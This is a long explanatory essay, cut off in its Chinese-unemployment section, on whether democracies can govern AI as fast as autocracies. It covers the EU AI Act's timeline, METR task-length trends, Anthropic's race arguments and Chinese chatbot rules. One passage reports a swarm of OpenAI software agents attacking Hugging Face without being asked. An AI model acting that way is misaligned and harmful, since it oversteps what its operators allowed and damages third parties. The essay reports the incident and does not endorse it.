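# Can democracies govern the AI transition if autocracies move faster?

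## What is the concern, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing work, security and government faster than institutions normally adapt, and many politicians, researchers and AI executives doubt that democracies can keep up. An elected government needs time to pass laws, answer to courts and voters, and persuade people who may lose their jobs or privacy. An autocratic government can order changes and silence those who object. If AI also gives a large advantage to whoever moves first, countries that stop to consult their citizens may find that other countries have already set the rules.

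The economist Carl Benedikt Frey wrote in The Korea Times' *China's biggest weakness on AI* (2026) that an authoritarian state can be a "deployment machine", while liberal democracies are "deliberation machines" that have to reckon with elections and unions. He was describing the argument more than endorsing it, since he went on to claim that China is slowing its own rollout. Gardels states the pessimistic version in the subtitle of *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026): "Open societies are at a disadvantage."

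The argument has five premises, the last of which is really a conclusion from the other four:

1. AI will bring rapid upheaval in work, security and government.
2. Democracies must win their citizens' consent for the way they respond, and that takes time.
3. Autocracies need no such consent and can act sooner.
4. Acting sooner gives a lasting advantage.
5. Democracies must therefore either shorten their deliberation or find ways to gain time.

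The sections that follow test these premises, each of which can fail on its own. If the advantage in premise 4 lasts only a few months because whoever comes second can copy the leader cheaply, a democracy that takes an extra year to legislate gives up some benefits but does not fall behind permanently. If autocratic rulers also have to worry about angry workers, premise 3 is at best half true, and both kinds of state face delays.

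The word "act" is also ambiguous, since it can mean building AI, using it, or regulating it. Congress is slow to make rules, but American companies do not wait for it before they train and sell models. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire describes a "current zero-regulatory environment" in the United States. He expects this to change once AI disrupts voters' own lives, and he thinks AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. He calculates that if capabilities keep doubling every four months, the best models will by then be 250 times more capable than those of 2026. On his account, slow lawmaking has left American AI largely unregulated without holding it back.

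The concern combines two worries. One is that a democracy will fall behind a rival state, and the other is that its laws will fall behind its own companies. A government that pushes its companies to build faster eases the first worry but makes the second worse.

### The basic terms

In a democracy, citizens can remove their rulers in free elections and can shape or refuse a policy through legislatures, courts and public consultation. An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers this way. Researchers classify countries differently. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a count in which autocracies outnumber democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in twenty years. *The Economist* uses its own scale, which rates the United States a "flawed" democracy, according to The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI*.

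Almost none of those 179 countries matters at the leading edge of AI, where "democracies" mostly means a handful of companies in the United States and "autocracies" mostly means China. *2028* (2026), published by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. General findings about how autocracies behave may therefore fit this case badly, because it involves one large and unusual state.

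A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a frontier model from 2024 is an ordinary one now. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, shows why governments care about these models. It can find weaknesses in software and chain them into attacks without human help. Defenders can use the same skill to fix software. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

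Compute is the computing power that companies need to train a model and run it for customers. It comes from advanced chips, the best of which are designed and made by American and allied firms. Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI capability to using more compute. Because chips are physical, a government can restrict their sale in ways it can't restrict the spread of ideas. That is why export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips and chip-making tools to named countries, come up in nearly every version of the argument.

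A lead is the number of months between one country's best models reaching a capability and another country's best models reaching it. If an American model first manages some task in April and a Chinese model first manages it in November, the American lead on that task is seven months. This measure covers only models. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that a country can also lead in robotics, cyber defence, factory use or the training of engineers, and that these leads need not belong to the same country. He has a point, and it matters for premise 4, because a lead in models gives a lasting advantage only if the leader can turn it into something the other side cannot match or counter.

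Pacing, unlike a pause, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

In a race dynamic, each side speeds up or cuts safeguards because it expects the other to do so, even if neither wants a race. Anthropic describes how, if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries could feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments could hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Anthropic concludes that a bigger American lead would make everyone more careful. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the side that is behind may speed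 up to close the gap.

### How the concern took shape

The idea of a national contest over AI comes in large part from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, translate its opening purpose as building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI, which is close to premise 4. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The drafters also claimed something like premise 3, crediting the socialist system with the ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings".

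The rest of the plan is less bold. It concedes that China lacked original results in core algorithms and high-end chips, and it leaves the choice of technology largely to companies. It lists job disruption and privacy violations among the risks, and calls for the first AI laws and a safety assessment system to be in place by 2025. The plan is good evidence of what the Chinese leadership hoped for, but it provides no evidence that an autocracy can achieve those goals faster.

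DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later said that governments and markets around the world "took notice" of the plan. Some American specialists reacted coolly. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing" but pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. They described the bureaucracy as only then "lurching into motion" behind the companies.

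By 2021 the tone had changed. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, then chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In an article that The Wire China carried in full, he called China a "peer technological competitor" and wrote, "We must prove that democracies can succeed in an era of technological revolution." He proposed alliances among democracies, joint research, common technical standards, export controls and as much investment as it takes. He worried about organisation and money, but did not raise the problem of consent in premise 2 or ask whether voters would need time to accept these measures.

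Anthropic moved the argument towards its present form. In January 2025, Amodei (2025) co-wrote an article in *The Wall Street Journal* urging the incoming Trump administration to secure a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. After the AI Action Summit in Paris the following month, Anthropic published a statement that called the meeting a missed opportunity and warned that "time is short". It predicted that, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems would amount to a new state full of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The company wanted the next summit to address the need for democracies to keep the lead, the security risks of AI, and the coming disruption of work. The statement included premises 1 and 4, but Anthropic did not yet connect them through the slowness of democratic politics.

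In May 2026 the company set out two imagined versions of 2028. In the first, the American government has tightened export controls and closed gaps in them, such as chip smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. It has also curbed distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies use that time to set the rules. In the second, the government has done none of this. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and they are cheap and good enough to spread quickly through China's economy and army and through poorer countries, so autocratic governments shape the norms.

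Anthropic presents the two scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. They differ mainly in US policy toward China, so comparing them cannot show how much other factors might matter. Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and "resilience", by which it means keeping a country politically stable through the economic transition. Public consent falls under resilience, which Anthropic calls important but declines to discuss in that paper.

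Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares legislatures to Treebeard, a wise, slow walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Two hobbits try to rouse him to defend his forest from an army that is felling it, and Amodei likens AI to the hobbits. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he writes, AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". But he also writes that governments have grave powers, and that it is usually for the best that they do not use them hastily.

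The same essay has the starkest statement of premise 4. Amodei suggested that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He offered no evidence for the comparison, and it depends on his forecast of how powerful AI will become. From this he argued for a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, and for domestic laws that pass "much faster than usual". These proposals mostly match the first half of premise 5, shorter deliberation. He also wanted policies that slow the loss of jobs to give society time to adapt, which is part of the second half.

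By September Amodei was asking for the technology itself to slow down. Two developments had changed his mind. AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, including outside inspectors in AI companies and coordination between governments. More generally, he argued that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would give it more time for public deliberation.

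This is the second half of premise 5, but added to a case about safety. Amodei dismissed the 2023 calls for a pause because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The same question applies to public deliberation, since extra months help only if legislatures and citizens use them. He also accepts the constraint that gives the argument its force. He once told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that the warning "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead" was "absolutely correct", and in the September essay he says democracies can slow only as far as the American lead allows.

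Anthropic competes in the market it describes. Clark (2025), a co-founder, introduced it to a congressional committee as "one of the world's most valuable and capable developers of frontier AI". Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, accuses the company of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would entrench its dominance.

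Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its premises false, and people outside the company hold similar views. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. McGuire likewise wants domestic regulation and the largest possible lead abroad. But Anthropic's claims about the size of the lead and what would extend it need support from someone with less to gain.

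### Three rival views

President Donald Trump holds that speed is the best protection. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters in September 2026, and in November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Many Americans disagree about the speed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

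Other critics think the race is exaggerated or self-made. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian calls the fear of China "less of a capability problem than a psychological one", because nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Bauschard warns that Beijing might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting while it still can.

A third group thinks advanced AI is dangerous enough that democracies should stop developing it regardless of what rivals do. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote in November 2026 that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Her demand, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, is not conditional on what China does.

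## Why are democracies slow to govern AI, and what do they gain from taking time?

In December 2026, Congress had still not agreed on what a law on frontier models should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The European Union's law, the AI Act, took more than three years to pass. Both cases seem to confirm premise 2, that consent takes time, but legislators in Brussels and Washington used that time very differently.

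### Where the time goes

The most basic reason democracies are slow is that several bodies can block a law. An American bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president can then veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of these stages. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the same text.

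Consultation adds months. The European Commission received 304 submissions on its AI proposal by August 2021, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments*. American agencies must usually publish a draft rule and respond to significant comments before finalising it. Companies and citizens can then challenge the rule in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress has reason to write its laws in more detail, which takes longer.

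Elections leave less time for legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026 John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, pointed to the tight schedule and said he saw no AI measure ready for a vote. But elections also pressure politicians to act. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged.

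From January 2027 the United States will have divided government, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president who opposes most restrictions on AI. This may matter less than it seems. *Divided We Govern* (1991), by the political scientist David Mayhew, found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress passed nearly as many important laws under divided government as under one-party control. When Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House in 2025 and 2026, they concentrated on supporting innovation rather than on safeguards.

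Lobbying can also stop a law. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy had not changed on most of them four years later, and the side defending existing policy had the advantage. American companies can already release most models without permission, so a company that wants no new rules benefits from every month Congress does nothing.

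Some of this delay allows for deliberation, but some helps only those who profit from it. One way to tell which is which is to check whether anything happened in the meantime that could have changed the decision. In Congress, often nothing does. In September, days after AI executives had given dire warnings about their own products, Republican senators held a policy lunch at which, several of them told Roll Call, they did not discuss AI regulation in depth. The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws does serve deliberation, because legislators can't settle who should govern the technology without arguing about it.

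### Regulatory lag and the Collingridge dilemma

Regulatory lag is the delay between a technology's arrival and effective rules for it. Legislating sooner does not solve the problem by itself because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can change a new technology easily but does not know what its effects will be. By the time it knows the effects, businesses and workers depend on the technology, and changing it is difficult and expensive.

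AI is difficult to regulate both early and late. The European Commission drafted its proposal for the AI Act more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could hardly have written good rules for a product nobody had used. But waiting carries a risk that it did not for most earlier technologies, because nobody can recall all the copies of a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work.

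Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this would mean early, modest rules that officials revise often. A legislature that needs three years for each revision cannot do this itself, so it would have to leave the details to a regulator, and voters would have less direct control over the rules.

### The AI Act as a worked example

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*), and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024). They reached a deal on 9 December 2023 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *AI Act enters into force*, 2024), just over 39 months after it was proposed.

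Nearly eight of those months came after the political deal and were spent on committee and plenary votes, a legal and linguistic check, the Council's final approval, and publication. Little of this was likely to change the substance of the law.

The earlier months did change the proposal. The Council narrowed the definition of an AI system, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. More importantly, the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, as Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) explain in *AI Act implementation timeline*. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the law would have predated ChatGPT and would probably have had no chapter on such models. This was partly luck, since the technology changed while legislators could still respond.

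AI kept improving in the meantime. A common way to measure this comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon, and "task length" below refers to h.

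In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives shorter doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days when counting only models since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. News reports often use four months, close to the 131-day figure.

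If task length doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T days. The AI Act took 39 months, or 1,198 days.

| Doubling time | Doublings during the AI Act's passage | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.6 | about 48 times |
| 196 days | 6.1 | about 69 times |
| 131 days | 9.1 | about 570 times |
| 4 months | 9.75 | about 860 times |
| 89 days | 13.5 | about 11,000 times |

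Small differences in the doubling time greatly change the estimated growth. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, and that rounding alone accounts for the gap between 48-fold and 69-fold growth. Its confidence interval for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of about 2,300-fold at the short end and 170-fold at the long end.

The rows also describe different periods. The slower rates fit the years when the EU was writing the law, while the faster ones are more relevant to a law proposed now. If a bill introduced in December 2026 also took 39 months, it would enter into force in March 2030. At a doubling every four months, models that can do a one-minute task at the start would be able to do a 14-hour one by the end. This assumes the pace holds, which nobody can know.

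The full delay was also longer than 39 months, because most of the Act's rules only began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the EU has postponed some duties further. Almost 32 months passed between the political deal and that date. At METR's 131-day doubling time, task length grew about 170 times in that period. For much of the delay, then, the EU was waiting rather than deliberating. It was giving companies time to prepare and waiting for technical standards, which the Commission had requested in May 2023 and which were running late two years later.

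### What task length does not measure

A 48-fold increase in task length does not make a model 48 times more capable, let alone 48 times more dangerous or useful. The same caution applies to McGuire's estimate of a 250-fold gain by 2028.

Task length also doesn't show how long a model can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours, and it may finish them much sooner. Its success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

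The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and a computer can check whether the model succeeded. METR compares them to work that a new hire or freelancer could do with little knowledge of the project. They don't test whether a model can negotiate with a customer. They also don't measure how many firms use AI or how many people lose their jobs to it, which is probably what a legislator most needs to know.

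Time-horizon estimates also have statistical problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier jump around 2024, which may partly explain why the doubling time was as short as 89 days.

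METR's estimates for individual models are less certain than the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' task lengths by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

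In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable readings above 16 hours. Its newest results, which use much longer and more open-ended tasks, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who add in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, but that the best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

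Results from inside companies are also lower than benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. He is probably right that benchmark task lengths overstate what AI can do in an office. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is still rising fast compared with the pace of a law that took 39 months.

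### What the time buys

Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. He told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write high-quality legislation. Whether extra time leads to good laws depends on how a legislature uses it.

A democracy that takes time can learn from the people its policies affect. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, local officials reported false harvest figures, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. The government kept the policies that had caused the famine in place for years. Sen also noted that democratic India avoided famines but did much worse at ending everyday hunger.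 Voters and journalists respond more readily to visible disasters than to gradual harm, so they might react faster to an AI-enabled attack than to a gradual loss of jobs.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence on the overall benefits of democracy. It uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 to compare countries that became democracies with countries that remained autocracies. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, which would make the later recovery look like an effect of democracy, so the paper adjusts for each country's income in the preceding years. Countries that democratised had about 20% higher income per person after 25 years. The paper links this partly to investment, schooling, economic reform and less social unrest.

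That is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that democratic procedure is mainly a burden. But this is the average effect of democracy as a whole, and it doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation. China, the autocracy that matters most here, grew much faster than most democracies for much of that period. A benefit that builds up over 25 years would also help little if AI changes the balance of power within five.

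Covid-19 is a closer comparison, because governments had to act within weeks. In *Democracy, Culture, and Contagion* (2020), Carl Benedikt Frey, whose phrase "deployment machine" describes the autocratic advantage, and two colleagues studied 111 countries using an index of lockdown strictness and Google's data on people's movements. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but for a given level of strictness, movement fell about 20% more in countries with democratically accountable governments. This fits the idea that people comply more readily with governments they can remove, though trust or income could explain some of the difference. Google's data did not cover China, the most important case here, so the finding may not apply there.

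Other evidence favours autocracies. Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki found that more democratic countries had more deaths per person, and had them sooner, in the first 100 days of the pandemic. Some autocracies probably hid deaths, which would exaggerate the difference. The two studies are compatible, because speed matters most at the start of a sudden crisis, while willing compliance matters more when people have to change their behaviour for a long time. A dangerous AI system that spreads in days would be more like the sudden crisis, and retraining millions of workers would be more like the long change.

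Laws that take longer to pass are also harder to undo. President Joe Biden issued his main executive order on AI in October 2023 without a vote in Congress, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. The Council and Parliament, by contrast, had to agree on a text again to amend the AI Act. This durability gives companies more reason to invest in complying. But it also makes a bad law harder to repeal, so it is a benefit only if legislators have used the time to get the law roughly right.

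### Would AI make closed systems more stable?

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks the openness that helps democracies correct mistakes could become a liability. His essay, published in The Jakarta Post (2025) and Nepali Times, revises his "J-curve" of two decades earlier, a graph of countries' stability against their openness. Its line is J-shaped because closed autocracies are fairly stable, partly open countries are the least stable, and mature democracies are the most stable.

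Bremmer argues that technology changes the shape of the J curve, which relates a country's openness to its stability. The early internet gave citizens information and favoured open societies. Digital surveillance and algorithms that shape what people see then moved power towards governments and large companies. As AI spreads, he expects the J to flatten into a shallow U, with very closed and very open societies both becoming more fragile. Later, if a few actors control the most advanced models, the curve could reverse and favour closed societies.

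Some evidence supports the claim about surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues studied police purchases of facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and those purchases reduced later unrest. The study covers one country and one older kind of AI, but it shows AI helping an autocracy keep control.

The rest of the argument is much less certain. Bremmer offers examples instead of data, and some of them, such as the weakening of the press and courts in Hungary and Turkey, began long before modern AI. Autocracies now slightly outnumber democracies, but this does not support his prediction about AI, because the general decline of democracy also began long before modern AI. A system can also be stable without being well governed, as when China's rulers survived the famine their policies had caused.

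*From the J Curve to the L Curve*, a later article from the Swiss business school IMD, argues that a country's stability now depends on its ability to develop, deploy and govern advanced technology, and no longer on its openness. This claim is also untested, but if it is right, a democracy that governs AI well could be stable.

Bremmer's essay also gives little support to democracies that want to deliberate less. In his account, the United States becomes more like China because a small group of technology executives gains influence over public life. He thinks decentralised, open-source AI could prevent this, but admits it would also make harmful capabilities easier to obtain. If concentrated power is the main danger, a democracy that weakens its courts and legislature to move faster would be undermining two of the institutions that could limit that power.

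## Do autocracies move faster with AI?

Premise 3 is that autocracies can act sooner because they need no consent. China wrote rules for chatbots much faster than the European Union wrote the AI Act. But Chinese companies have not been the first to build frontier models, and a smaller share of people seem to use AI in China than in the United States or the leading European countries.

### Building frontier models

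The best Chinese models have so far come out months after the best American ones, so authoritarian rule has not put China in front, though it may have helped China get close. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate that authoritarian governments can direct money and institutions towards AI in ways that democracies can't. The Chinese government makes policy for the AI industry and also supplies it, buys from it and invests in it.

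Her other example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where a state-funded institute released a language model called Falcon in 2023. Falcon matched or beat models from Meta and Google by several measures, but it was well behind OpenAI's GPT-4. The UAE also depends on American companies for much of its progress. Its leading AI company, G42, signed a $100 million deal with the Californian firm Cerebras for a supercomputer, and Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42.

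China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which is often cited as an example of what a determined state can do. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and that cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips but can't make up for the advanced ones they lack. A government can get new power stations built fairly quickly, but it can't get advanced chips from factories that don't yet have the know-how to make them.

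### Putting AI to use

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan for using AI in science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (State Council, 2025). Under a companion plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), officials are to select 1,000 model enterprises.

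These percentages are easy to misread because the State Council does not define the penetration rate or give a starting figure. Its list of smart devices includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, home appliances, wearables and robots. People who replace an old phone with an AI phone could therefore count towards the target even if they never use the AI features. Qian thinks many Americans overestimate China because they mistake such ambitions for achievements.

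The most widely cited comparison of AI use comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's 2025 estimates as 15.4% for China and 26.3% for the United States. The UAE ranked first (59.4%), followed by Singapore (58.6%), Norway (45.3%) and Ireland (41.7%). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the UAE at 70.1% by early 2026 and the United States at 31.3%, in 21st place. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* ranks Qatar, another Gulf monarchy, tenth with 41.8%.

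These figures do not divide neatly by type of government. The UAE is an autocracy, Singapore holds elections but has had the same ruling party since 1959, and Norway and Ireland are well-established democracies. All four are small, rich and well connected. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* attributes the leading countries' high adoption to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI, which elected governments can make too.

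China's figure is also one of the least reliable. Microsoft starts from activity on Windows computers and adjusts for other devices, but many Chinese people use AI through domestic phone apps. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet users, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, more than twice Microsoft's share.

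Surveys also show higher use in the United States than Microsoft's estimate does. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. The real gap between the countries is probably smaller than the 18 points between the surveys, because the Chinese survey also covers children and pensioners. Still, both methods put the United States ahead, and neither is evidence that China's government has pushed its population to adopt AI faster.

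China looks stronger in factories. Its companies installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But democratic South Korea had more than twice as many robots per worker as China in 2023. Many of these robots contain little AI, so they are better evidence of how fast China automates than of how fast it adopts new AI models.

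### Making rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took comments for a month. It and six other agencies issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

The agencies softened the draft considerably. It would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and model output, which no developer could do. The final version required them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The agencies also removed a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and they exempted models that companies do not offer to the public in mainland China. Beijing did not need anyone's consent to issue these rules, but it asked for advice and accepted some of it, mostly changes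 that favoured the industry.

A company that wants to offer a public chatbot must assess its security and file the results with the regulator. In practice officials test the model themselves, and the company waits for their acceptance before it opens the service. This amounts to pre-deployment approval, meaning that a model may not be released until a public authority has permitted it. A technical standard from February 2024 explains what companies must check:

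- The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright.
- When testers draw 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, which stops companies from passing by making the model refuse everything.

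China had a system for approving chatbots years before the United States had agreed on a federal law, but much of that system protects the Communist Party from citizens' speech. The tests concentrate on what a model says and were not designed to find out whether it could attack computer networks or escape its developer's control.

China's early regulation also slowed its companies down. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until 31 August, after the regulator had approved it. By then, ChatGPT had been open to the American public for nine months. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the process did not stop the industry. But a state that regulates early may deploy later, so it is misleading to speak of a single "autocratic speed".

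The Chinese government has used the same approach for other kinds of AI. The table shows how long its rules took to go from public draft to taking effect, with two laws from democracies for comparison.

| Rules | Draft or bill | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 186 |
| China: synthetic media | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 347 |
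| China: generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |
| China: labels on AI content | 14 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 352 |
| China: human-like services | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 200 |
| California: companion chatbots | 30 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 336 |
| EU: AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |

The five Chinese measures took 1,211 days in total, about as long as the AI Act alone. They resemble the early, modest and frequently revised rules that Collingridge recommended. But comparing the times overstates China's speed, because agencies wrote all five measures, while the AI Act is a broad law that had to pass a parliament and 27 national governments. China has been slow with that kind of legislation. Its 2017 plan called for the first AI laws by 2025, but in August 2025 it had no general AI law and the State Council was still promising to "advance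 legislative work".

Democracies can also act quickly when a regulator already has the power to act. At the end of March 2023, before China had published its draft, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls.

The rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, are a closer comparison. China moved from draft to rule faster than California, but California started earlier and finished first. The Chinese draft told companies to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over when a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering children emotional companionship. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like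 agents as the rules approached. California's law, which had by then been in force for more than six months, requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

### Jobs and the fear of unrest

China's leaders don't have to win competitive elections, but they still have reason to worry about unemployment because it can lead to unrest. In June 2023, the unemployment rate among young people in Chinese cities was 21.3%. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the rate for several months, and when it resumed, it left out students.

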